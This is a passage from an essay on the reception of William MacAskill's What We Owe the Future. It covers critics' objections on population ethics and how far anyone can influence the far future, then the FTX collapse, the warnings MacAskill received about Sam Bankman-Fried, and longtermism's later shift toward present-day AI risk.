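MacAskill replies that every theory of population ethics has some unattractive implication. He and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that the Repugnant Conclusion is not by itself a decisive reason to reject a theory. Because he is uncertain which theory is right, he also sets a low "critical level" of happiness that a life must exceed before it adds value. With a critical level of 1, adding people with a happiness of 0.01 would make the world worse, but a world of 500 billion people with a happiness of 2 would still be better than World A.

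Alexander would rather keep World A. If he had to choose a rule, it would be that creating lives below zero is bad and creating positive but below-average lives is neutral or slightly bad. If a philosopher then derived something horrible from that rule, Alexander would abandon the rule too, and refuse to extend any set of principles to infinity. He admits this is anti-intellectual. It also means turning down 5 billion good lives in World B that would make nobody else worse off. Still, it is reasonable to be more confident that the last world is worse than the first than that every step between them is sound, even without knowing which step is wrong.

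Plant objected that MacAskill told general readers the premises were simple and not particularly controversial, then relied on a theory that many philosophers reject. He thought "hypothetical people count" would have been a more accurate first premise, and one that more readers would have questioned. He did not blame MacAskill for failing to solve a problem that has divided philosophers for decades.

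### Would the dangers of this century be reason enough?

Alexander didn't think the population puzzles affected the practical advice much. He saw little need to invoke longtermism to justify work on AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war, because all three might kill people alive now. He thought telling someone under 50 that AI could kill them and everyone they know was a better pitch than asking them to care about the year 30,000. Eli Lifland, whose estimate of AI risk was much higher than MacAskill's, replied that putting existential risks first with any confidence requires longtermism. Alexander answered that even in Lifland's analysis of present-day benefits, AI risk was the most cost-effective cause, with only animal welfare close to it.

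The answer depends on how much it costs to reduce the risk. Suppose a health charity can save a life for $5,000, and a programme would cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the programme would save 8,000 lives in expectation, so it beats the charity if it costs less than $40 million. If Setiya's 8 trillion future people count equally, it beats the charity at any price up to about $40 billion. Alexander is right about programmes that cost less than $40 million. Longtermism changes the answer for those that cost between $40 million and about $40 billion, but no reviewer showed how many of the movement's projects belong in each group.

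Longtermism also matters more for some of MacAskill's proposals than for others. He wants people to leave the remaining easily mined coal in the ground partly so that survivors of a collapse could industrialise again, which does little for anyone alive today. Value lock-in is a more important case. A regime that was tolerable for its first subjects could still entrench bad values for thousands of years, mostly harming people born much later.

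Plant largely agreed with Alexander about the priorities. He wrote that we already have reason to care about pandemics, wars and liberal values, and that longtermism is neither necessary nor sufficient to put them first. He added that AGI had come to seem a very present concern since OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, after the book was published. MacAskill advises people to favour actions that look good across many possible futures, and such actions will often look good in the near term as well. That makes the advice safer, but also makes it harder to see why accepting it would amount to a "moral revolution".

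### Can anyone steer the distant future?

Plant's doubts carry some weight because he was not hostile to the movement. He founded the Happier Lives Institute, which looks for cost-effective ways to improve wellbeing, and a grant from MacAskill's Forethought Foundation helped fund his work on the review. He wanted to share MacAskill's enthusiasm but found no historical example in the book that clearly passed its three-part test of significance, persistence and contingency.

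MacAskill gives more space to the abolition of slavery than to any other example. His evidence, much of which Alexander quotes, is that abolition went against Britain's economic interests. The government spent £20 million compensating slave owners, equal to 40% of the Treasury's annual expenditure, and from 1807 to 1867 the campaign against the slave trade cost the country almost 2% of national income a year. This is good evidence that moral conviction mattered, but much weaker evidence that slavery would have lasted indefinitely without those particular campaigners, and MacAskill reports that scholars disagree.

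Plant finds it hard to believe that nobody else would have ended slavery if the early abolitionists had not. Judging from campaigns for the rights of women, gay people and animals, he thinks many people tend to reach similar ideas at about the same time, so one campaigner brings a change forward by decades. Even if the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, which he considers a generous assumption, that is 0.03% of a million years.

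Kelsey Piper, a journalist who shares MacAskill's longtermism, made a similar criticism in the magazine Asterisk. She thought he was too easily satisfied with showing that some people had changed the course of history, and asked how many others had tried and failed, or had founded institutions that later abandoned their values. She pointed out that GiveWell, which evaluates charities for effective altruists, had spent more than a decade studying whether deworming children is cost-effective and had narrowed its uncertainty only a little. If the effects of a deworming pill are that hard to measure, we should expect to know very little about how a moral campaign will affect people a thousand years from now.

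MacAskill answers by comparing longtermism to an expedition into unknown country, which can prepare without knowing exactly what it will face. City Journal's reviewer added that every political project has to predict something, and that some long-range predictions are easy, such as that an asteroid strike would make extinction more likely. The reviewer also argued that if the future matters more than the present, even a small chance of helping it is worth more than a large chance of helping people now. This argument fails as it stands, because the size of the chance matters as much as the size of the future. Piper says MacAskill himself does not want to rest the case on tiny probabilities.

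The longtermist case is strongest for preventing extinction, because we know extinction's effects would last without having to trace them through centuries of politics. Piper thinks this work is also more concrete than changing a society's values, because engineers can design better protective equipment and public health agencies can look for new pathogens in wastewater. Plant asked why we should expect to succeed where earlier generations had not, and called the appeal to AGI worryingly like special pleading. He noted that MacAskill had argued in an academic paper against the idea that we live at the most pivotal time in history. But earlier generations had no nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, and a time can be unusually dangerous without being the most important in history.

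Averting one catastrophe is not enough to secure a million-year future. If the risk of extinction stayed at one in six every century, humanity would last about 600 years on average, far short of the million years in MacAskill's calculations. For humanity to last that long, the risk has to fall and stay low, and someone has to show how today's actions would bring that about.

### The weaker claim and the charge of softened presentation

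Torres charged that MacAskill chose the weak form of longtermism for marketing reasons, based on a 2019 forum post quoted in Salon. In the post, MacAskill compared a weaker and a stronger definition of longtermism. He was more sympathetic to the stronger one and thought it was probably right, but he chose the weaker one, partly because it appealed to more of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, and because the movement would achieve most of its aims if people accepted the weaker definition.

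The quotations support Torres's account of how the word got its definition. They don't show that the book's argument is dishonest, since an author may defend the part of a view that needs the fewest assumptions. MacAskill had also defended the stronger view publicly in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, where they argued that their conclusion survives plausible departures from total utilitarianism. Hayden Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, later questioned whether critics such as Setiya and Plant could reject longtermism as easily as they supposed. The book itself, however, mentions strong longtermism only in an appendix, as The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* pointed out. MacAskill also put his AI estimates in an endnote.

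Torres also objected that the book barely mentions digital people, conscious beings who would live in computer simulations. Greaves and MacAskill had estimated that the Milky Way alone could hold 10^45 of them. When a Reddit user asked, MacAskill said he had wanted to discuss digital minds but ran out of space. Torres guessed that he instead feared the subject would put readers off. Lack of space is not a very convincing reason in a book whose appendices, by Piper's account, rival the main text in length, but Torres had no direct evidence of another motive.

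The weaker claim changes what MacAskill asks of people. Bykvist lists the book's concessions to ordinary morality: we may favour ourselves and those close to us, we should not violate rights for the greater good, and nobody has a duty to have more children. MacAskill says only that we should do much more for future generations than we do now. It would be unfair to object that he tells us in this book to sacrifice millions of living people for trillions of possible ones.

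But the concessions leave its demands vague. Plant observed that philosophers matter, that there could be many of them and that we can improve their lives, but it doesn't follow that helping them is a key moral priority. That conclusion would require comparing philosophers with other groups, and MacAskill never compares future generations with, say, the global poor. Bykvist thought the modest version was barely revolutionary, since the Swedish constitution already tells public institutions to promote a good environment for present and future generations. He also doubted that the concessions would hold. MacAskill recommends a compromise between moral theories when we are unsure which is correct, and a theory that counts trillions of future lives could easily dominate that compromise even if we think it unlikely to be true.

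### The cost to people alive now

Christine Emba, a columnist at the Washington Post, thought future people were a convenient group to help. In her article, which City Journal quotes, she wrote that people who don't exist yet, unlike a living community, "can't complain or criticize or interfere". She thought longtermists could also avoid criticising the systems that had made them or their donors rich. This is a fair warning about incentives, although it doesn't show that the future matters less. Bykvist suggested an official ombudsman for future generations because people who can't complain may need others to speak for them.

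The New Republic's reviewer was harsher, presenting longtermism as a philosophy for billionaires that demands sacrifices from everyone else. The review's most damaging material comes from other longtermists' work, including a 2013 dissertation in which Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries produce more innovation. MacAskill does not argue for that in the book. The reviewer's criticism of the book's own treatment of climate change was stronger. MacAskill writes that he finds it hard to see how even 7 to 9.5°C of warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation, and that richer countries would be able to adapt. He does call such warming bad and recommends work on clean energy. But a reader in the tropics, where he expects outdoor labour to become increasingly difficult,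 might reasonably think that survival of the species is too low a standard.

Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), asked who should make the sacrifices and who gets to decide. In their example, it would be absurd for governments to devote a quarter of all human resources to stopping asteroids, but also foolish to spend nothing. They also worried that technology companies could use distant dangers to distract the public from harms their products were already causing. Barton Swaim was more dismissive in the Wall Street Journal, mocking the idea of a 35-year-old academic pronouncing on the next million years and saying MacAskill owed his readers an apology.

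Kelsey Piper answered the worry that longtermism neglects people alive today in a separate Vox article, *Caring About the Future Doesn't Mean Ignoring the Present*. Using data from GiveWell, she argued that effective altruism was growing on all fronts, including its work for people in poverty today. The critics had offered no comparable figures. Piper had a stake in the debate, since she wrote for Vox's Future Perfect section, which The New Republic noted had received money from effective altruist donors, but the giving figures don't depend on her sympathies. They are evidence against the claim that longtermism had already diverted money from the poor. They don't show how much more the poor would have received without longtermism, and a movement with growing funds can put off choices that a fixed budget would force.

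## The FTX collapse and how it changed the view of the campaign

When *What We Owe the Future* came out, MacAskill had known Sam Bankman-Fried for about ten years. Bajekal writes that they met in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means*, Bankman-Fried talked about working for animal welfare, and MacAskill suggested that he take a highly paid job instead and donate the money. The effective altruism movement calls this "earning to give".

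Bankman-Fried went into finance, and in 2017 he founded the crypto trading firm Alameda Research with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill co-founded. TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, describes Alameda as a project of the movement from the start. Wealthy effective altruists provided the early capital, and most of the first employees came from the movement. Bankman-Fried started the exchange FTX in 2019, and his fortune peaked at $26.5 billion, according to Fortune (2022). In 2021 MacAskill got in touch to ask whether he still planned to give it away.

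### The donor in August 2022

By the time of the book launch, a fall in crypto prices had cut Bankman-Fried's fortune to $12.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg estimate that Bajekal quoted in TIME. His grantmaking fund for longtermist projects, the FTX Future Fund, had opened in February with plans to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the fund. Within four months it had committed more than $130 million, mostly to longtermist causes. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, had spent roughly $123 million on such causes in all of 2021, or 28% of its total of about $440 million. Bankman-Fried had quickly become as important a funder of longtermism as Moskovitz.

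The fund gave more than $160 million in less than nine months. About a fifth of that went to three organisations connected to MacAskill, by TIME's count:

| Organisation | MacAskill's connection | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Member of the advisory board | $17.9 million |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Co-founder | $13.9 million |
| Global Priorities Institute | Chair of the advisory board | $1.2 million |

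MacAskill's conflict of interest concerned his influence, since he advised a fund that paid for institutions he had helped to build. Nothing suggests that he profited personally, and he gave the proceeds of the book to charity.

The August profiles had already raised the issue of the movement's dependence on a few donors. Bajekal wrote that the vast majority of its new wealth came from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, whose combined fortunes were larger than the Ford and Rockefeller foundations' total endowments. MacAskill told her that people had misused the ideas of every moral movement, and gave the example of Stalin exploiting Marx's concern for workers. This was partly why he thought effective altruism needed leaders who took their own moral obligations seriously. He and Toby Ord had promised to donate everything they earned above a set sum.

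Lewis-Kraus was blunter in the New Yorker. In passages that forum readers copied out, he wrote that the community's priorities were "prone to capture by its funders", and quoted the researcher Zoe Cremer's complaint about having to listen to three-hour podcasts with Bankman-Fried: "He's good at crypto so he must be good at public policy". Another member disliked the "Ponzi-ishness" of spending so much of the money on recruiting members. These critics gave sensible warnings about who would set the movement's agenda, but they did not warn that the money might belong to somebody else.

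Bankman-Fried also took part in the launch. MacAskill invited a group of prominent people to celebrate publication at Eleven Madison Park, a vegan restaurant in New York where dinner cost $438 a head, and wrote that the evening "is hosted by my friend, Sam Bankman-Fried". The dinner is the clearest link between FTX and the campaign, because the anonymous source for the disputed $10 million publicity budget named Moskovitz as a funder, not Bankman-Fried.

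### The collapse and MacAskill's statement

In the week of 7 November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX after learning how closely its finances were tied to Alameda's. The exchange stopped withdrawals by 9 November and filed for bankruptcy by the 11th. More than $8 billion of customers' money was gone. A month earlier, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) had reported that Bankman-Fried planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year.

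The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. In their letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, they wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had funded them, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Beckstead and MacAskill signed it, as did Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked on the book. Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants (updated)* (2022) reported that philosophers were among those left waiting for money, mainly for projects on AI, effective altruism and the long-term future.

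MacAskill responded in a Twitter thread, which he reposted on the forum as *A personal statement on FTX*. He thought it more likely than not that FTX had used customers' deposits to rescue Alameda. If so, he wrote, he was outraged at Bankman-Fried and ashamed of having been deceived, and those responsible had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He also acknowledged that some of FTX's reputation came from ideas he had spent his career promoting, and wrote that he was ashamed if that goodwill had "laundered fraud".

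The thread quoted passages from *What We Owe the Future* and Ord's *The Precipice* to show that the movement had always opposed "ends justify the means" reasoning. MacAskill's book, published before the fraud came to light, does contain such warnings. In a passage that TIME quoted, he writes that many people in history did "bad things while believing they were doing good", and he urges readers to try hard not to join them. He also writes that we should not violate rights for the greater good.

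The principle may not fit the rest of the philosophy, and the Prindle Institute's article explains why the statement struck some readers as odd. If effective altruists use evidence to work out what does the most good, it is not obvious why they should keep a moral rule when the evidence favours breaking it. They could answer that people who break such rules usually get caught and damage their own cause. But that would mean breaking the rule is wrong mostly because of the risk of getting caught, and someone who expects to keep a secret can easily persuade himself that his case is the exception.

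A year and a half later, MacAskill (2024) gave a better answer in *Personal reflections on FTX*. He wrote that utilitarianism is only one plausible moral view, and that anyone unsure which view is right should respect common-sense prohibitions as well as consequences. That is a reason not to steal even when nobody will find out. But the argument works only if the prohibitions limit what the calculation can justify. If they were simply weighed against consequences, the trillions of future lives that worried Bykvist would outweigh them. MacAskill said he believed that moral uncertainty leads, "very roughly speaking", to something like a view with such limits.

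In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judge rejected his request for a new trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On 12 June an appeals court upheld the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that he had applied for a presidential pardon that same week.

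### What the movement's leaders had heard

The most damaging questions for MacAskill were about 2018. In April of that year, four Alameda executives called Bankman-Fried to a meeting and offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive. In a document they had prepared, which TIME obtained, they accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They also wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused to resign, and the four left instead, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

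TIME's sources said that Mac Aulay and others took these concerns to MacAskill, Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. One senior figure wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". Bankman-Fried was on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism at the time and left in 2019.

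None of the people who raised concerns said they had warned of a specific crime, and prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019. A former Alameda employee wrote in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that those who left in 2018 did so before FTX existed, so they could not have had first-hand knowledge of its improper dealings with Alameda. They could report only on Bankman-Fried's character and how he ran a company.

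In his 2024 reflections, MacAskill said that the people who left had described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and inclined to double down when he should have accepted a lower return, and that they had expected Alameda to fail. When the business became enormously successful and attracted leading investors, MacAskill concluded that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. The main investor in the dispute had kept some money in Alameda, and by 2022 several of Bankman-Fried's former critics were advising the Future Fund, taking its grants or trading on FTX. MacAskill showed a draft of this account to several people who had left or cut their investment, and they told him it was accurate.

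Forum readers raised two objections to MacAskill's account. One replied that the critics' later behaviour was "completely meaningless" as evidence, because staying close to FTX gave them access to its money. Another pointed out that MacAskill listed only complaints about competence, while TIME's sources said they had told him about dishonesty. The second objection is more serious, and his account does not answer it.

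Outsiders did no better at predicting the fraud. In March 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on customers' funds that year at 1.3%. One forum member had privately estimated the annual risk at 10% in November 2021, but was thinking of hackers and bad investments. The member had lowered the estimate to 5% by March 2022, and lost savings in the bankruptcy.

It would be unreasonable, then, to blame MacAskill for failing to foresee the theft of billions of dollars. His public and private support for Bankman-Fried is harder to excuse. In 2022 he texted Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether he vouched for him. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied. MacAskill later explained that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment, and that he was in touch with Musk himself because Musk had pledged to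 give away at least half of a fortune then worth over $200 billion. This explains why he introduced the two men, but not why he vouched for Bankman-Fried. If TIME's sources are right about what they told him, he had heard enough not to do so.

Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, commissioned an investigation from the law firm Mintz in December 2022. MacAskill cited the investigation when he declined to answer TIME's questions. He says he had a blog post ready by March 2023, but that Mintz feared it would influence other witnesses and nearly threatened to resign over it. The firm finished its report by December 2023, and MacAskill spoke publicly the following spring. Some forum members were still asking for a more thorough and public inquiry after he had spoken.

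### Were the ideas to blame?

In a second New Yorker article, on 1 December 2022, Lewis-Kraus (2022) observed that earlier financial criminals such as Bernie Madoff had not been associated with any school of philosophy. Bankman-Fried, by contrast, had publicized his association with one. One FTX advertisement showed his photograph beside the line "I'm on crypto because I want to make the biggest global impact for good".

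Peter Singer's essay *Has FTX Debacle Discredited Effective Altruism* (2022), published in Common Dreams, quotes the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, who wondered whether Sam Bankman-Fried had reasoned that his plan to give the money away justified the risk to customers. Singer defended the movement, but he and MacAskill, two of its best-known philosophers, gave the public rather different answers about ends and means within weeks of each other. Another printing of the essay, *Has FTX Collapse Discredited Effective Altruism* (2022), introduces Singer as holding that the end sometimes does justify the means.

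Ryan Carey, a forum member, made the fullest case from inside effective altruism that the movement had contributed to the fraud. In the discussion under MacAskill's reflections, he argued that most of FTX's leaders were effective altruists, that investors from the movement had helped to fund it, and that Bankman-Fried's giving and apparent frugality improved his reputation. Above all, Carey thought that Bankman-Fried held an extreme version of the movement's ideas. He was a risk-neutral utilitarian, meaning that he judged a bet only by its average result, whatever the chance of ruin.

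Risk neutrality can be dangerous when bets are repeated. Suppose a donor can stake his whole fortune on a 20% chance of multiplying it by six. On average he ends up with 1.2 times what he had, so a risk-neutral donor accepts. If he then bets his winnings the same way, the average rises to 1.44 times the original fortune, but there is a 96% chance that he ends up with nothing. A selfish person would usually stop long before this, because a second billion adds little to one life, but an altruist may keep betting if he thinks every extra dollar saves as many lives as the last. This argument covers only the donor's own money. To justify taking customers' deposits, he would also have to believe that their rights don't count, a view that MacAskill's book rejects.

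Carey also argued that effective altruists had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history while making up about a millionth of the world's population. This argument is much weaker than it sounds because it rests on essentially one fraud. Almost any small group that happened to include a fraudster like Bernie Madoff would look just as bad.

A former Alameda employee who had clashed with Bankman-Fried more than almost anyone disagreed with Carey's diagnosis in a comment under the Future Fund's resignation letter. The former employee agreed that Bankman-Fried thought rules did not apply to him and that ends justified means, but did not think effective altruism had made him that way, saying he had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good. The Washington Post's editorial board thought that one alleged fraudster did not discredit a movement whose members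 had mostly been furious with him.

Other critics focused more on the movement's courtship of the rich than on Bankman-Fried's reasoning. In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, the philosophers Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Joshua Stein warned that the movement could end up as a "playground for wealthy donors". In an essay for WIRED, the philosopher Leif Wenar (2024) described how "small-time philosophers captured some big-bet billionaires, who in turn captured the philosophers", and accused the movement's founders of escaping the accountability that Bankman-Fried now faced. Crary (2023) went further and argued that longtermism draws attention away from present misery and leaves harmful social and economic arrangements in place. On that view, it was natural for a crypto billionaire to fund longtermism, and his crimes only made the relationship more visible.

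The criticism of the courtship of Bankman-Fried seems to me the best supported. Nobody can know whether he would have been honest if he had never heard of utilitarianism, but two people have described how his wealth and standing protected him. An early Alameda employee told TIME that his standing in the movement, and his closeness to MacAskill, discouraged people who hoped to work there from speaking out. Someone who had worked closely with MacAskill said that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich.

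### From good people to good institutions

In August 2022, MacAskill responded to concerns about big donors largely by appealing to their character. He now thinks that was a mistake. In his 2024 reflections, he blames a "halo effect", in which people assumed that somebody devoted to helping others must also be honest. Before advising the Future Fund, he had asked a successful crypto investor about Bankman-Fried and was told, "He is a god." He wrote that it would have helped far more to know that FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer.

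When FTX collapsed, MacAskill was on the board of Effective Ventures, an adviser to the Future Fund and the movement's best-known advocate. The first two roles made it hard to be an advocate, and he decided to stay off boards for a while. He also compared effective altruists to drivers on a road with a 30 mph limit where nearly everybody does 35. He thought doing 35 may have been acceptable before FTX, but that they should now keep to 30. One reader answered that Bankman-Fried had been doing 60, and that the real failure was that people who saw it had not stopped him. That seems right, because a movement full of scrupulous people can still be unable to restrain its largest donor.

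MacAskill returned to the subject in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, a podcast interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. He called his friendship with Bankman-Fried "a matter of great shame" and thought that arrogance and the corrupting effects of power and success were to blame. He said that people who win bets that others think foolish can start to believe that everyone else is merely in the way. But he rejected the idea that the remedy is to find and remove the bad people, because he thinks most people are capable of serious wrongdoing in the wrong circumstances. He still defends earning to give for a minority of people, provided they avoid seriously unethical work.

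### Longtermism after FTX

The collapse changed how many people were introduced to longtermism. TIME had covered it sympathetically in an August cover story, but in November Vice explained it in *OK WTF Is Longtermism*, under a headline calling it the tech-elite ideology that led to the collapse. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* dates a change in the public mood to that month. Early in 2023 TIME published allegations of widespread sexual harassment in the effective altruism (EA) movement, which New Statesman (2023) called a further blow to its reputation. MacAskill later wrote that FTX had given people "an enormous stick to hit EA with", and that many now wanted to dissociate themselves from the movement.

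Meanwhile, one of the main risks discussed in the book was becoming a mainstream concern. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November the British government held an international summit on AI safety. The statement didn't mention future generations, and hardly needed to, because it described a danger to people already alive. Scott Alexander had recommended making much the same argument in his review of the book.

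MacAskill's presentation has moved in that direction. He still uses the word longtermism and believes in the idea. But when Mounk asked why anyone should work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war, he began with people alive today. He thought such work might do as much good for them per dollar as malaria nets. He then gave the effect on later generations as an additional reason. He ranked AI first among the dangers and said he did not regard its problems as long-term issues. His April 2024 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking covered whether AI should become the movement's main or even only focus.

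It is unclear how many organisations dropped the word "longtermism", or whether those that did were trying to escape its association with FTX. The scandal's effect is hard to isolate because, around the same time, powerful AI came to seem likely within a decade or two. Campaigners then had less need for an argument about the next million years, and might have stopped leading with it even without the scandal.
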